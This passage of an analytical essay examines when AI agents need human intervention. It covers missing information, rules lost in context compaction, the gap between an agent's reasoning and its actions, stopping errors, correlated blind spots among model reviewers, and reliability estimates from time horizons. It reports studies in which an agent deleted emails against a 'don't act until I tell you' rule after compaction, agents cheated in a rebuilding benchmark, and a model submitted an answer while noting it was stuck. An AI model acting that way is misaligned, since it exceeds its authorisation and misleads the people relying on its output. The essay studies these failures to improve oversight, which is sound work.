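Trinh and colleagues scored the agents' questions in two ways. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. On database tasks, Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% and a precision of 54%. On coding tasks, its recall was 35% and its precision was 26%.

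A recall of 61% might seem respectable, but an agent has to close every gap to pass. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61, independently, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 actually scored. (The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which scored 17.3%, so its useful questions were probably concentrated in certain tasks.)

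Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions without looking at the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A questionnaire at the start would therefore have missed most of what the agent later needed to know.

The better problem-solvers among these models weren't reliably better at asking for missing information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coding score with full information, 84.7%, but passed only 5.3% of the tasks when it had to decide what to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

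Other agents ask too much, so telling agents to ask about everything isn't a solution. GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of its runs on Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, and a model reviewer judged that 38% of these exchanges contained unnecessary questions. For coding tasks with missing details, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more, because irrelevant or unusable material in the context window offsets whatever else they learn.

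Much of the guessing came from the harness and its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial products and found that agents rarely used the built-in tools for asking questions. Some of the products discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code. When the researchers added a new tool for asking and firmer instructions on when to use it, the pass rate of OpenAI's coding agent Codex rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code did better when the instructions stopped it from skipping questions that the existing code seemed to answer.

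Training helps too. In the original study, Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. They rewarded each question that asked for information that was actually missing, penalised each one that didn't, and added a bonus for the share of missing information the model found. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, so it probably learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

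These results date quickly. In early June 2026, the best score on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page was 27.67%, by Claude Opus 4.7. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, apparently on the same measure. It isn't clear whether the models have become better at recognising missing information in general or whether their developers trained them on tasks like these, 200 of which are public. The score also doesn't penalise needless questions. Even so, these two agents fail only about a fifth and a third of the tasks, compared with nearly three quarters for the best agent in June, so it would now be wrong to say that the best agents can't tell when to ask.

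Interventions can become more frequent when an agent gets better at asking questions. When Codex's pass rate rose to 53%, its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Codex had needed the same answers before but had guessed them, so the higher count doesn't mean it had become more dependent on people. A lower count is an improvement only if the agent succeeds at least as often.

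### The argument from learning on the job

Many of the facts that people give to agents are things a colleague would have picked up by now. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks models' inability to learn this way is the main reason they can't yet replace employees. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending perhaps a hundred hours on tools that would tidy transcripts, pick clips and help to write essays. He rates the models five out of ten at these jobs, but it bothers him more that they don't improve with practice as a person would. A new human editor might also start at five, but after a few months of corrections would know what Patel wants. A model loses those corrections when its session ends, so he has to supply the same facts again.

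Writing the corrections down works for a rule such as "cut the greetings", as long as the agent keeps the rule and consults it. The AI Village agents that forgot their Twitter accounts show how this can fail, since a summary preserves only what the agent selected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a partial remedy. In Codex, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements missing from its notes.

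Models can also take more text into account at once. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of picking the right one of eight similar items in texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens (pieces of words), compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. These are the developer's own claims, and finding an item in a long text is easier than working out what an editor likes from months of corrections. The scores give less reason to expect that people will have to intervene repeatedly in one long project because the agent forgets. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent improves at a job over a year.

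Some of what Patel wants may be hard to put into notes, because he might recognise a good clip without being able to say what makes it good. But his past choices show his taste, and a developer could train a model further on several hundred of them. If that worked, the agent would have learned the job without continual learning.

Patel doesn't think the obstacle is permanent. He expects early, flawed versions of continual learning to appear before a full solution, and he points out that copies of a model could pool what each had learned, which human employees can't do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubts that the solution is close because AI companies pay heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. That spending would make little sense if a model could soon learn those skills at work as people do. This is suggestive, but a company that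 expected such a model in two years might still reasonably pay for the training, because it could sell the skills in the meantime.

Continual learning would mainly remove repeated interventions. In *MatHarness*'s terms, people would do once the work they now do in every run. Some questions would remain, since even a good employee has to ask which Maria the manager means. But employees also learn some things without being told, from meetings and from watching how colleagues react, and an agent with access to the same conversations might too. The argument therefore supports the current claim well for jobs that depend on a lot of local knowledge, but gives little support to the permanent claim.

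### Running the test

To find out whether a logged fact intervention needed a human, the evaluator puts the files, tools and instructions back as they were at the start of the run and repeats the task several times in each of three ways, with nobody stepping in:

1. without the fact;
2. with the fact in writing from the start;
3. without the written fact, but with a tool or a login that would let the agent find it.

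| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeds without the fact | It can infer the fact or doesn't need it |
| It fails without the fact, but succeeds with the written fact and with the tool | The tool can replace the person |
| It succeeds with the written fact but not with the tool | It didn't look, or the tool didn't lead to the fact |
| It fails even with the written fact | The person supplied something else, such as a reminder at the right moment |

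For the collision in Sumner's translation of Bun, the evaluator could tell every copy of Claude from the start that other copies share its folder, or give each copy a command that lists the others. If the copies then stop discarding one another's work in repeated runs, no human needs to be watching at minute two to supply that fact. If they have the information and still run the same commands, the problem was probably a lack of attention.

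When no tool can find the fact, the written version shows only that a person can supply it before the run instead of during it. It can also make this look easier than it is, because the evaluator already knows which fact will matter, and an agent given a single sentence about shared folders will probably guess that it is important. It is fairer to put the fact among other things the owner might have written down at the time, and to ask whether the owner could have known to include it. The drop in recall from 61% to 11% suggests that people who write instructions will often miss such facts too.

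The evaluator should then keep the written fact for the next ten or twenty tasks and count how many similar interventions it prevents. Konrad's preference for one branch per wave would apply to every later wave of his build, but a note about which Maria the manager meant on Tuesday may not be useful by Friday.

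## Testing whether a reminder or a decision needs a human to supply it

An agent can fail even when it has every fact it needs. It may overlook an instruction from an hour ago, work out the right move but make a different one, or stop with half the job undone. A person who steps in then gives it little or no new information, so a message that takes no human judgment to write is more likely to work than it would be if the agent were missing a fact. An evaluator can test this by sending such a message in place of the person's and checking whether the agent does as well.

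### How an agent loses sight of what it has

Some reminders only restore an instruction that the harness has discarded. When a context window fills up, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received an automatic message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The summary included the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

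Newer models also lose rules this way, though some lose far fewer than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet use. On average, an agent's first summary left out about one of the three rules, and its tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

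Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. The summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements for the product, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that an agent can see what it is building by re-reading its files, whereas a ban usually exists only in the conversation. Timing compaction differently hardly changed the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a company that looks only at scores could miss the loss. (The lost rules don't explain why agents started to cheat in the program-building test, because the cheating began before the first compaction.)

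Text can also lose its influence on a model while it is still in the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the text grew longer, even though it still contained all the relevant information. Given OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, those results are out of date for retrieval. But a retrieval test tells the model to look for an item, and nothing prompts an agent to look for a rule it has forgotten.

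Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated the effect in a small model, Qwen3-8B, which had to process 400 records and number each answer. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, but the model's work on the individual records did not clearly change. The model was evidently taking the count from its own previous answer. When Serval changed the number in one of those answers by ten, the model kept the wrong count in all 20 runs. With a one-line reminder of the true count before each record, it corrected itself within two steps in all 20.

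Longer reminders can cause mistakes. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model began to make mistakes about which records it had already seen, within 25 steps in every run. The one-line reminder also came from software that already held the right answer, an advantage few real reminders have.

An agent's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum by looking up one number per turn in a list they could see. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not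 affected by these errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns helped, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

Most current agents reason before they act, so this problem has probably become smaller since 2025. Where it remains, a harness could use a timer to tell the agent to start again from a clean copy, instead of a person doing so.

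### Knowing the right move and making another

Researchers call the difference between what a model works out and what it then does the *knowing-doing gap*. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a simple game. An agent has 50 presses to share among ten buttons with different average payouts, which it has to discover. A well-known method is to press the button with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which in a common version is

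$$U_t(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average payout of button $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is large for buttons the agent has hardly tried and infinite for those it hasn't tried, so the agent explores the buttons before settling on one.

Google's Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, wrote out this method and identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button the method recommended only 21% of the time. Someone watching would have told it to try the others. Schmied and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that made the agent try every button once at the start. Gemma2 27B then played almost as well as the method itself, so in this game, at least,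 no human had to supply the reminder.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it follows the steps itself. The remedy in that case is to have a computer run the code.

More recent models still show a gap between identifying problems and acting on them well, but its size varies by model. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent restocks an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. It has to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from delivery times, prices and inspection results, and it explains each order in writing. A score of 0 matches a simple restocking rule that ignores all warning signs, and a score of 1 matches a statistical method that sees the same data as the agent. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84 to 88% of the hidden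 problems, usually within a week, but they scored 0.49, 0.62, −0.23 and −0.13 respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, which did worse than the simple rule, named the problems slightly faster than the other two.

In one run, Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested. Weeks later, with no stock left, it declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, although those units were stuck behind the congestion it had reported. Its decision didn't account for its own earlier report, so a reminder that the port was congested might have been enough to correct it.

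DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake. When a canal closed for two weeks, the agent locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and customers were buying about 20 a week. Telling it to act on its diagnosis would have made things worse.

These agents also may not have known what to do. An agent can name a problem without knowing how large a response it calls for. Deb and Krishnan gave their statistical method the exact probabilities behind the simulation but gave the agents only a description in words, so missing knowledge may explain some of the gap.

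Results from medicine also suggest that simply pushing agents to decide can lead to wrong decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer cases and found that they had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision in 3.1 to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this least often, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

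### When to stop, and which option to take

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. In *premature termination*, the agent stops before it has met the task's requirements. In a *termination miss*, it keeps working after giving its final answer. Other agents fail to choose between workable options. They ask a question whose answer makes no difference, or abandon each plan for the next before any has had time to succeed.

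When an agent stops depends on the harness as well as the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared harnesses that end a run when the agent writes a special marker with harnesses that end it when the agent stops calling tools. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the marker, and 22.7% of the marker runs stopped because the marker was missing. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the marker may not account for the whole difference.

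A stricter stopping rule can replace the person who tells an agent that it hasn't finished. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), researchers started agents partway through tasks. In 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller, the agents stopped without adequate evidence that the work was complete. When they could stop only with such evidence, this never happened. One likely drawback of the stricter rule is that some agents will keep working after they have finished.

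Agents seem to be worse at holding back than at acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refrain on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were 21 points more accurate when they should act than when they should refrain. Telling every hesitating agent to go ahead therefore pushes agents toward the mistake they already make more often, which is acting when they should refrain.

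Whether a choice needs a person at all depends on how much the options differ by the owner's standards. Let $u(o)$ be the value of option $o$ to the owner. If software picks one of $n$ options at random, the average loss compared with the best option is

$$L = \max_o u(o) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_o u(o).$$

When $L$ is smaller than the loss from interrupting the owner and waiting for a reply, choosing at random is better. Suppose an agent asks at six in the evening which of two file formats to use for settings, and the owner replies at nine the next morning. If the owner would be equally happy with either, asking wasted fifteen hours. If the agent is choosing a logo, $L$ may be large, and only the owner can say which one they prefer unless their earlier choices reveal it.

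The formula assumes that only the result matters, so it doesn't cover authority interventions. A coin can't consent to deleting a customer's account.

### Replacing the person's message

For each reminder or decision in the log, the evaluator restores the run to the moment just before the person wrote. The agent then continues from there several times with the original message and several times with each of these substitutes:

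| What replaces the person's message | What an equally good result suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent would have recovered alone |
| "Continue" | It needed only a push |
| A fixed reminder of its instructions | It needed reminding, but not by someone who understood the situation |
| A random choice among its own options | The options were about equally good |
| A message from a second model that reads the same log | A model could have noticed or decided |

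Software should make the random choice. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), even leading models are bad at making random choices themselves, so an agent that picks "at random" may be following a preference.

Timing can make a substitute for the person look better than it is. If the evaluator inserts the reminder at the point where the person stepped in, the test still depends on the person noticing that something was wrong. A fairer test sends the reminder at fixed intervals, or whenever the harness detects a repeated error, and counts any harm it does in the parts of the run that were going well. The evaluator also has to count side effects. In the inbox experiment, "continue" kept the agent working, and an evaluator who checked only whether the inbox got tidier would have called it a success.

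"Equally good" requires a lot of runs. If the agent succeeds at a rate of about $p$ and the evaluator makes $n$ independent replays with each message, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two messages is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.75$, 50 replays in each condition give a margin of error of 17 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 580 in each. Few companies will run that many for one intervention, so it makes sense to pool similar interventions.

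The closest published experiment is *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026), although it involved no human. Vats ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 tasks in a computer terminal, three times under each of five conditions. At set moments, such as after repeated failures or when the agent asked to finish, a controller could tell it to carry on, investigate, recover, check its work or give up. One controller was Jev, a small model built to choose among fixed options. Another picked at random, matching how often Jev had chosen each option in earlier trials.

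| Who answered | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 73.0% | $0.177 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 |
| Random choice | 71.4% | $0.156 |

None of the controllers clearly improved on leaving the agent alone, mainly because the agent rarely needed advice. In runs without a controller, its work was correct 87% of the time when it asked to finish, so most requests to check again were wasted. The controllers that looked at the situation before answering also made runs more expensive. But the margin of error was more than ten points and 14 of the 21 tasks were easy, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

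None of the controllers that stood in for a person ever decided to give up, even on a task that failed in all 15 runs, and most of the unaided agent's failures ended at a time or spending limit. (The random controller couldn't give up, because Jev had never done so in the earlier trials.) Stappers did, when he called off Claude's stuck search. Vats doesn't show whether a person would have recognised the hopeless runs in time, but calling off a failing plan looks harder to automate than telling an agent to carry on.

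Software already routinely tells agents to carry on, so a person doesn't have to type the message. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents tended to stop early, so whenever one wrote a message without calling a tool, the harness told it that it had plenty of time left and should take the next step. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar automatic nudge that the AI Village added for idle agents.

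A *restart loop* goes further: each time the agent stops, the harness restarts it with the original prompt, usually in an empty context window, and the agent continues from the files it left behind. This should help with two of the problems above, because the prompt restores every original rule verbatim and the empty window contains none of the agent's earlier mistakes. But the empty window also lacks the reasons for the agent's earlier decisions, so the agent may retry a failed approach unless it wrote the failure down. The loop also needs a separate stopping condition, such as a test or a budget.

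Written plans also help only if the agent rereads them. Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but this did no better than an ordinary summary. Kozobarich reports that the AI Village agents also write extensive records and then don't reread them. Having the harness add the important lines to the agent's context is therefore safer. Wang and colleagues built a tool that keeps a user's rules apart from the summary and adds them back after every compaction. Over 90% of the rules then survived, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction.

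Even a clearly visible reminder doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. For deletions, a harness that blocks the delete command until the user approves would be better than any reminder.

### Would better models remove these interventions first?

There is good theoretical reason to expect this, because an agent can't work out which Maria the manager meant if the evidence fits both, however intelligent it is. An agent that gets a reminder already has what it needs, so a sufficiently capable one could do without the reminder. It could also do without a human's decision between options whose merits it can work out for itself.

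Some of the evidence fits. Reasoning before answering removed the influence of earlier errors in the Qwen3 models. GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules from its summaries than GPT-5.3-Codex, an older OpenAI model, but it also has a larger context window, and Salle and colleagues can't tell whether that explains the difference. Training can narrow the knowing-doing gap directly, but the small model trained in *PaperGuide* (2026) still turned correct reasoning into the correct action only 50.3% of the time, up from 41.6% for the model it was based on.

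Models have improved less clearly at knowing when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* found that no model scored above 60%, whatever its size or release date, and the models that completed the most tasks weren't much better at refraining. The *STOCKTAKE* agents differed widely in how well they acted on nearly identical diagnoses. Both studies date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Scores on recognising missing information nearly tripled between June and October, so these figures may not hold for long either.

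The claim is therefore plausible for reminders of stated rules and for pushes to continue. It is much less certain for decisions to stop, hold back or respond less strongly, which require judgement that hasn't reliably improved along with the ability to complete tasks. People may also give fewer reminders even if models haven't improved, because a harness can already supply many of them. To tell the causes apart, a company would have to change the model and keep the harness the same.

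### Faults that look normal from the inside

Critics of the claim argue that an agent can't notice a fault that its whole workflow treats as normal. In Konrad's build, neither the lead agent nor its auditors flagged the stray branches, because every step was consistent with the steps before it. A second copy of the model may miss the same faults if it replaces Konrad.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each misses a fault with probability $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

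$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If each reviewer misses the fault 20% of the time ($m = 0.2$), two independent reviewers both miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. With a correlation of 1, both miss it 20% of the time, so the second reviewer catches no additional faults.

Language models' errors are far from independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. (Some of these may be mistakes in the official answers, which would make the models look more alike in error than they are.)

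A better model or one from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

The same pattern still appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Lucky guesses account for some of that, but it suggests that blind spots shared by all the models are much rarer than those shared by most of them. The vote had no way to tell which model was right. A test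 can often do that in programming, and a model could look up the statute for a legal question.

Exam questions are also an imperfect guide to how models handle workflows, because an exam directs the model to the problem. Konrad's auditors weren't checking the workflow, so their not mentioning the fault doesn't show that a model couldn't have seen it. A fair test would give a second model the same log and ask what it would change about how the work is organised. The second model should form its opinion before it reads the first agent's, since agents can persuade one another to doubt things that are true. Kozobarich describes Village agents who came to doubt an accurate, timestamped record after one agent confidently denied it.

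People also have blind spots, especially about workflows they designed. To compare them with models, an evaluator can plant a fault at the very start of a run, such as a wrong unit of measurement, so that all the later work is consistent with it. Fresh copies of the same model, models from other developers and people who don't know the project then review the log. They also review some sound logs, to measure how often each reviewer raises a false alarm. If another model catches the planted faults as often as the people do, the company can use it for faults of that kind. Faults that only the people catch can be added to the next run's standing instructions as fixed reminders. Because the evaluator has to think of every planted fault, a good result is weak evidence about faults nobody has thought of yet.

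## Calculating how reliable an agent is when left alone

Suppose a company wants an agent to succeed in 99% of its runs on an eight-hour task before it stops assigning someone to help. It could run the agent alone and count its successes, but even an agent that never failed would need 299 runs before the company could rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Someone would also have to judge all those results, which at eight hours each represent more than a year of skilled work. Evaluators therefore tend to test an agent on tasks where it fails often and use the results to calculate its reliability where failures are rarer.

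### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit, has skilled professionals do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon, $H$, is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

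A horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than the professionals did. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less.

The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score them. A horizon therefore measures how an agent performs when it already has the facts it needs. A longer horizon would not by itself make up for missing facts like those Pu and colleagues withheld.

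METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Anyone who wants the 99% figure has to assume something about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest assumption comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. If a task consists of many small steps, the agent has to get every one right, and each carries the same independent risk, then the chance of success falls exponentially with length:

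$$S(T) = 2^{-T/H}.$$

$S(T)$ is the success rate on a task that takes a person time $T$. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. The horizon for any required success rate $p$ follows by solving for $T$:

$$T_p = H \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

This gives a horizon of $0.32H$ for 80% reliability, $0.15H$ for 90%, and $0.0145H$ for 99%. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 80% reliability on tasks of about five hours and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes.

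Ord offered this as a rough regularity in one set of tasks. It fitted the data about as well as the original curve, but had one adjustable number instead of two. He also took it as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from their own mistakes, since otherwise an early error would not so often make the whole task fail.

### Too many failures on short tasks

Three agents have published horizons at both levels, so we can use them for a quick test. The GPT-5 figures are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that reproduces them from the evaluation report. The figures for all three agents come from the older version of the task suite.

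| Agent | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The formula fits the first agent well and the last one badly. These are single noisy estimates, but errors in this direction are common. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

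So the real curve is flatter than the formula's. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant-rate agent with the same 50% horizon would. Someone who needs high reliability has to stay with short tasks, where the formula is too optimistic.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, $\kappa$:

$$S(T) = 2^{-(T/H)^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is Ord's formula, and a smaller $\kappa$ makes the curve flatter. Every model had a $\kappa$ below 1, with the leading ones between about 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. Larger models had lower error rates overall, but $\kappa$ didn't depend on size. Persuaded by this result, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put $\kappa$ near 0.6 for most agents. At that value, an agent with a 16-hour horizon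 reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under a constant rate.

I would be wrong to take the 50 seconds literally.

The data contain too few very short tasks to determine the curve's shape for tasks of that length. Hamilton's curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

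### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

Mixing easy and hard tasks produces a flat curve even when an agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the early stages, or that a company could have someone watch the first hour and then leave. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It succeeds on 84% of half-hour tasks. A single constant rate across all tasks would then give 25% success at four hours, but the agent actually succeeds on 45%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier tasks.

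Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that no curve of the usual kinds, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises during each task. Repeated runs help show whether the risk changes. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the agent should succeed in both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds in a single two-hour run. If the risk falls during a task, the agent should succeed in both one-hour runs less often than in a single two-hour run.

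For five leading models on the older task suite, Zhao found that double successes were too common for the risk to be falling. On the newer suite, the answer depended on how the human times were obtained. The result on the older suite could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that human time is only a loose guide to what agents find hard. Nobody can separate these explanations without running the same task at several lengths, so horizon data give a company no good reason to stop watching an agent after the first hour.

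Experiments that vary task length directly also show that success doesn't always decline in the same way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three possible curves for the decline across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success typically stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit spoils everything after it.

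*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, argues that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. One Qwen3 model's success rate fell from 75.8% on short tasks to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant failure rate predicts 33%. But the average over all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than 34%. Averaging over strong and weak models makes the decline look slower, just as mixing tasks does, so neither comparison settles whether the paper is right.

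### Two agents with the same average

A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the tasks GPT-5 always completed would have needed nobody to supervise it, but if the company had relied on the average success rate of about 50%, it would have assigned someone to every run.

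An agent with an average success rate of 50% could be completely reliable on half its tasks, which matters for the claim at the start that an agent falls short on every task of a certain kind. To find out which half, the company has to run each kind of task several times.

A Princeton study that first appeared in February 2026 measures this kind of repeatability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's *outcome consistency* over $N$ tasks as

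$$C_{\rm out} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2\hat p_i - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at task $i$. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the others scores 1. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but only the first lets its user learn what to delegate.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures. Others check whether the agent takes similar steps and costs a similar amount each time, and whether it still works when instructions are rephrased or tools fail. The rest cover whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. The conference version applies the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but the overall reliability score improved only slightly,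 and models from different companies scored similarly.

That finding doesn't rule out a rise in $R_0$, the share of unaided runs that succeed, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately keep accuracy out of their reliability score. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, while one that reaches the right answer by varied routes loses points. The finding does suggest that users have not become much better at predicting which runs will go wrong, so someone has to stay on standby even as failures become rarer. The study also leaves rule-breaking out of the overall score, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

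### What checks and retries add

So far the agent has had one attempt with nobody looking at the result. Suppose instead that someone divides the task into $n$ parts, a verifier checks each part, and the agent gets one retry when the verifier rejects its work. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent gets a part right in one attempt, $c$ the share of wrong results that the verifier catches, and $f$ the share of right results that it rejects by mistake. If the second attempt stands whatever its quality, the part ends up right with probability

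$$q = p + p(1-p)(c-f),$$

and the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. A verifier that rejects good work as often as bad work ($c = f$) adds nothing.

An unchecked agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at a 16-hour task 50% of the time. If the task is split into four four-hour parts, the agent's chance of succeeding at each part is $p = 2^{-4/16} = 0.84$. The table shows how different verifiers affect its reliability.

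| Division of the task | Catches every error | Catches half the errors | Catches half and rejects 10% of good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 75% | 63% | 60% |
| Four parts of 4 hours | 90% | 68% | 64% |
| Sixteen parts of 1 hour | 97% | 70% | 65% |

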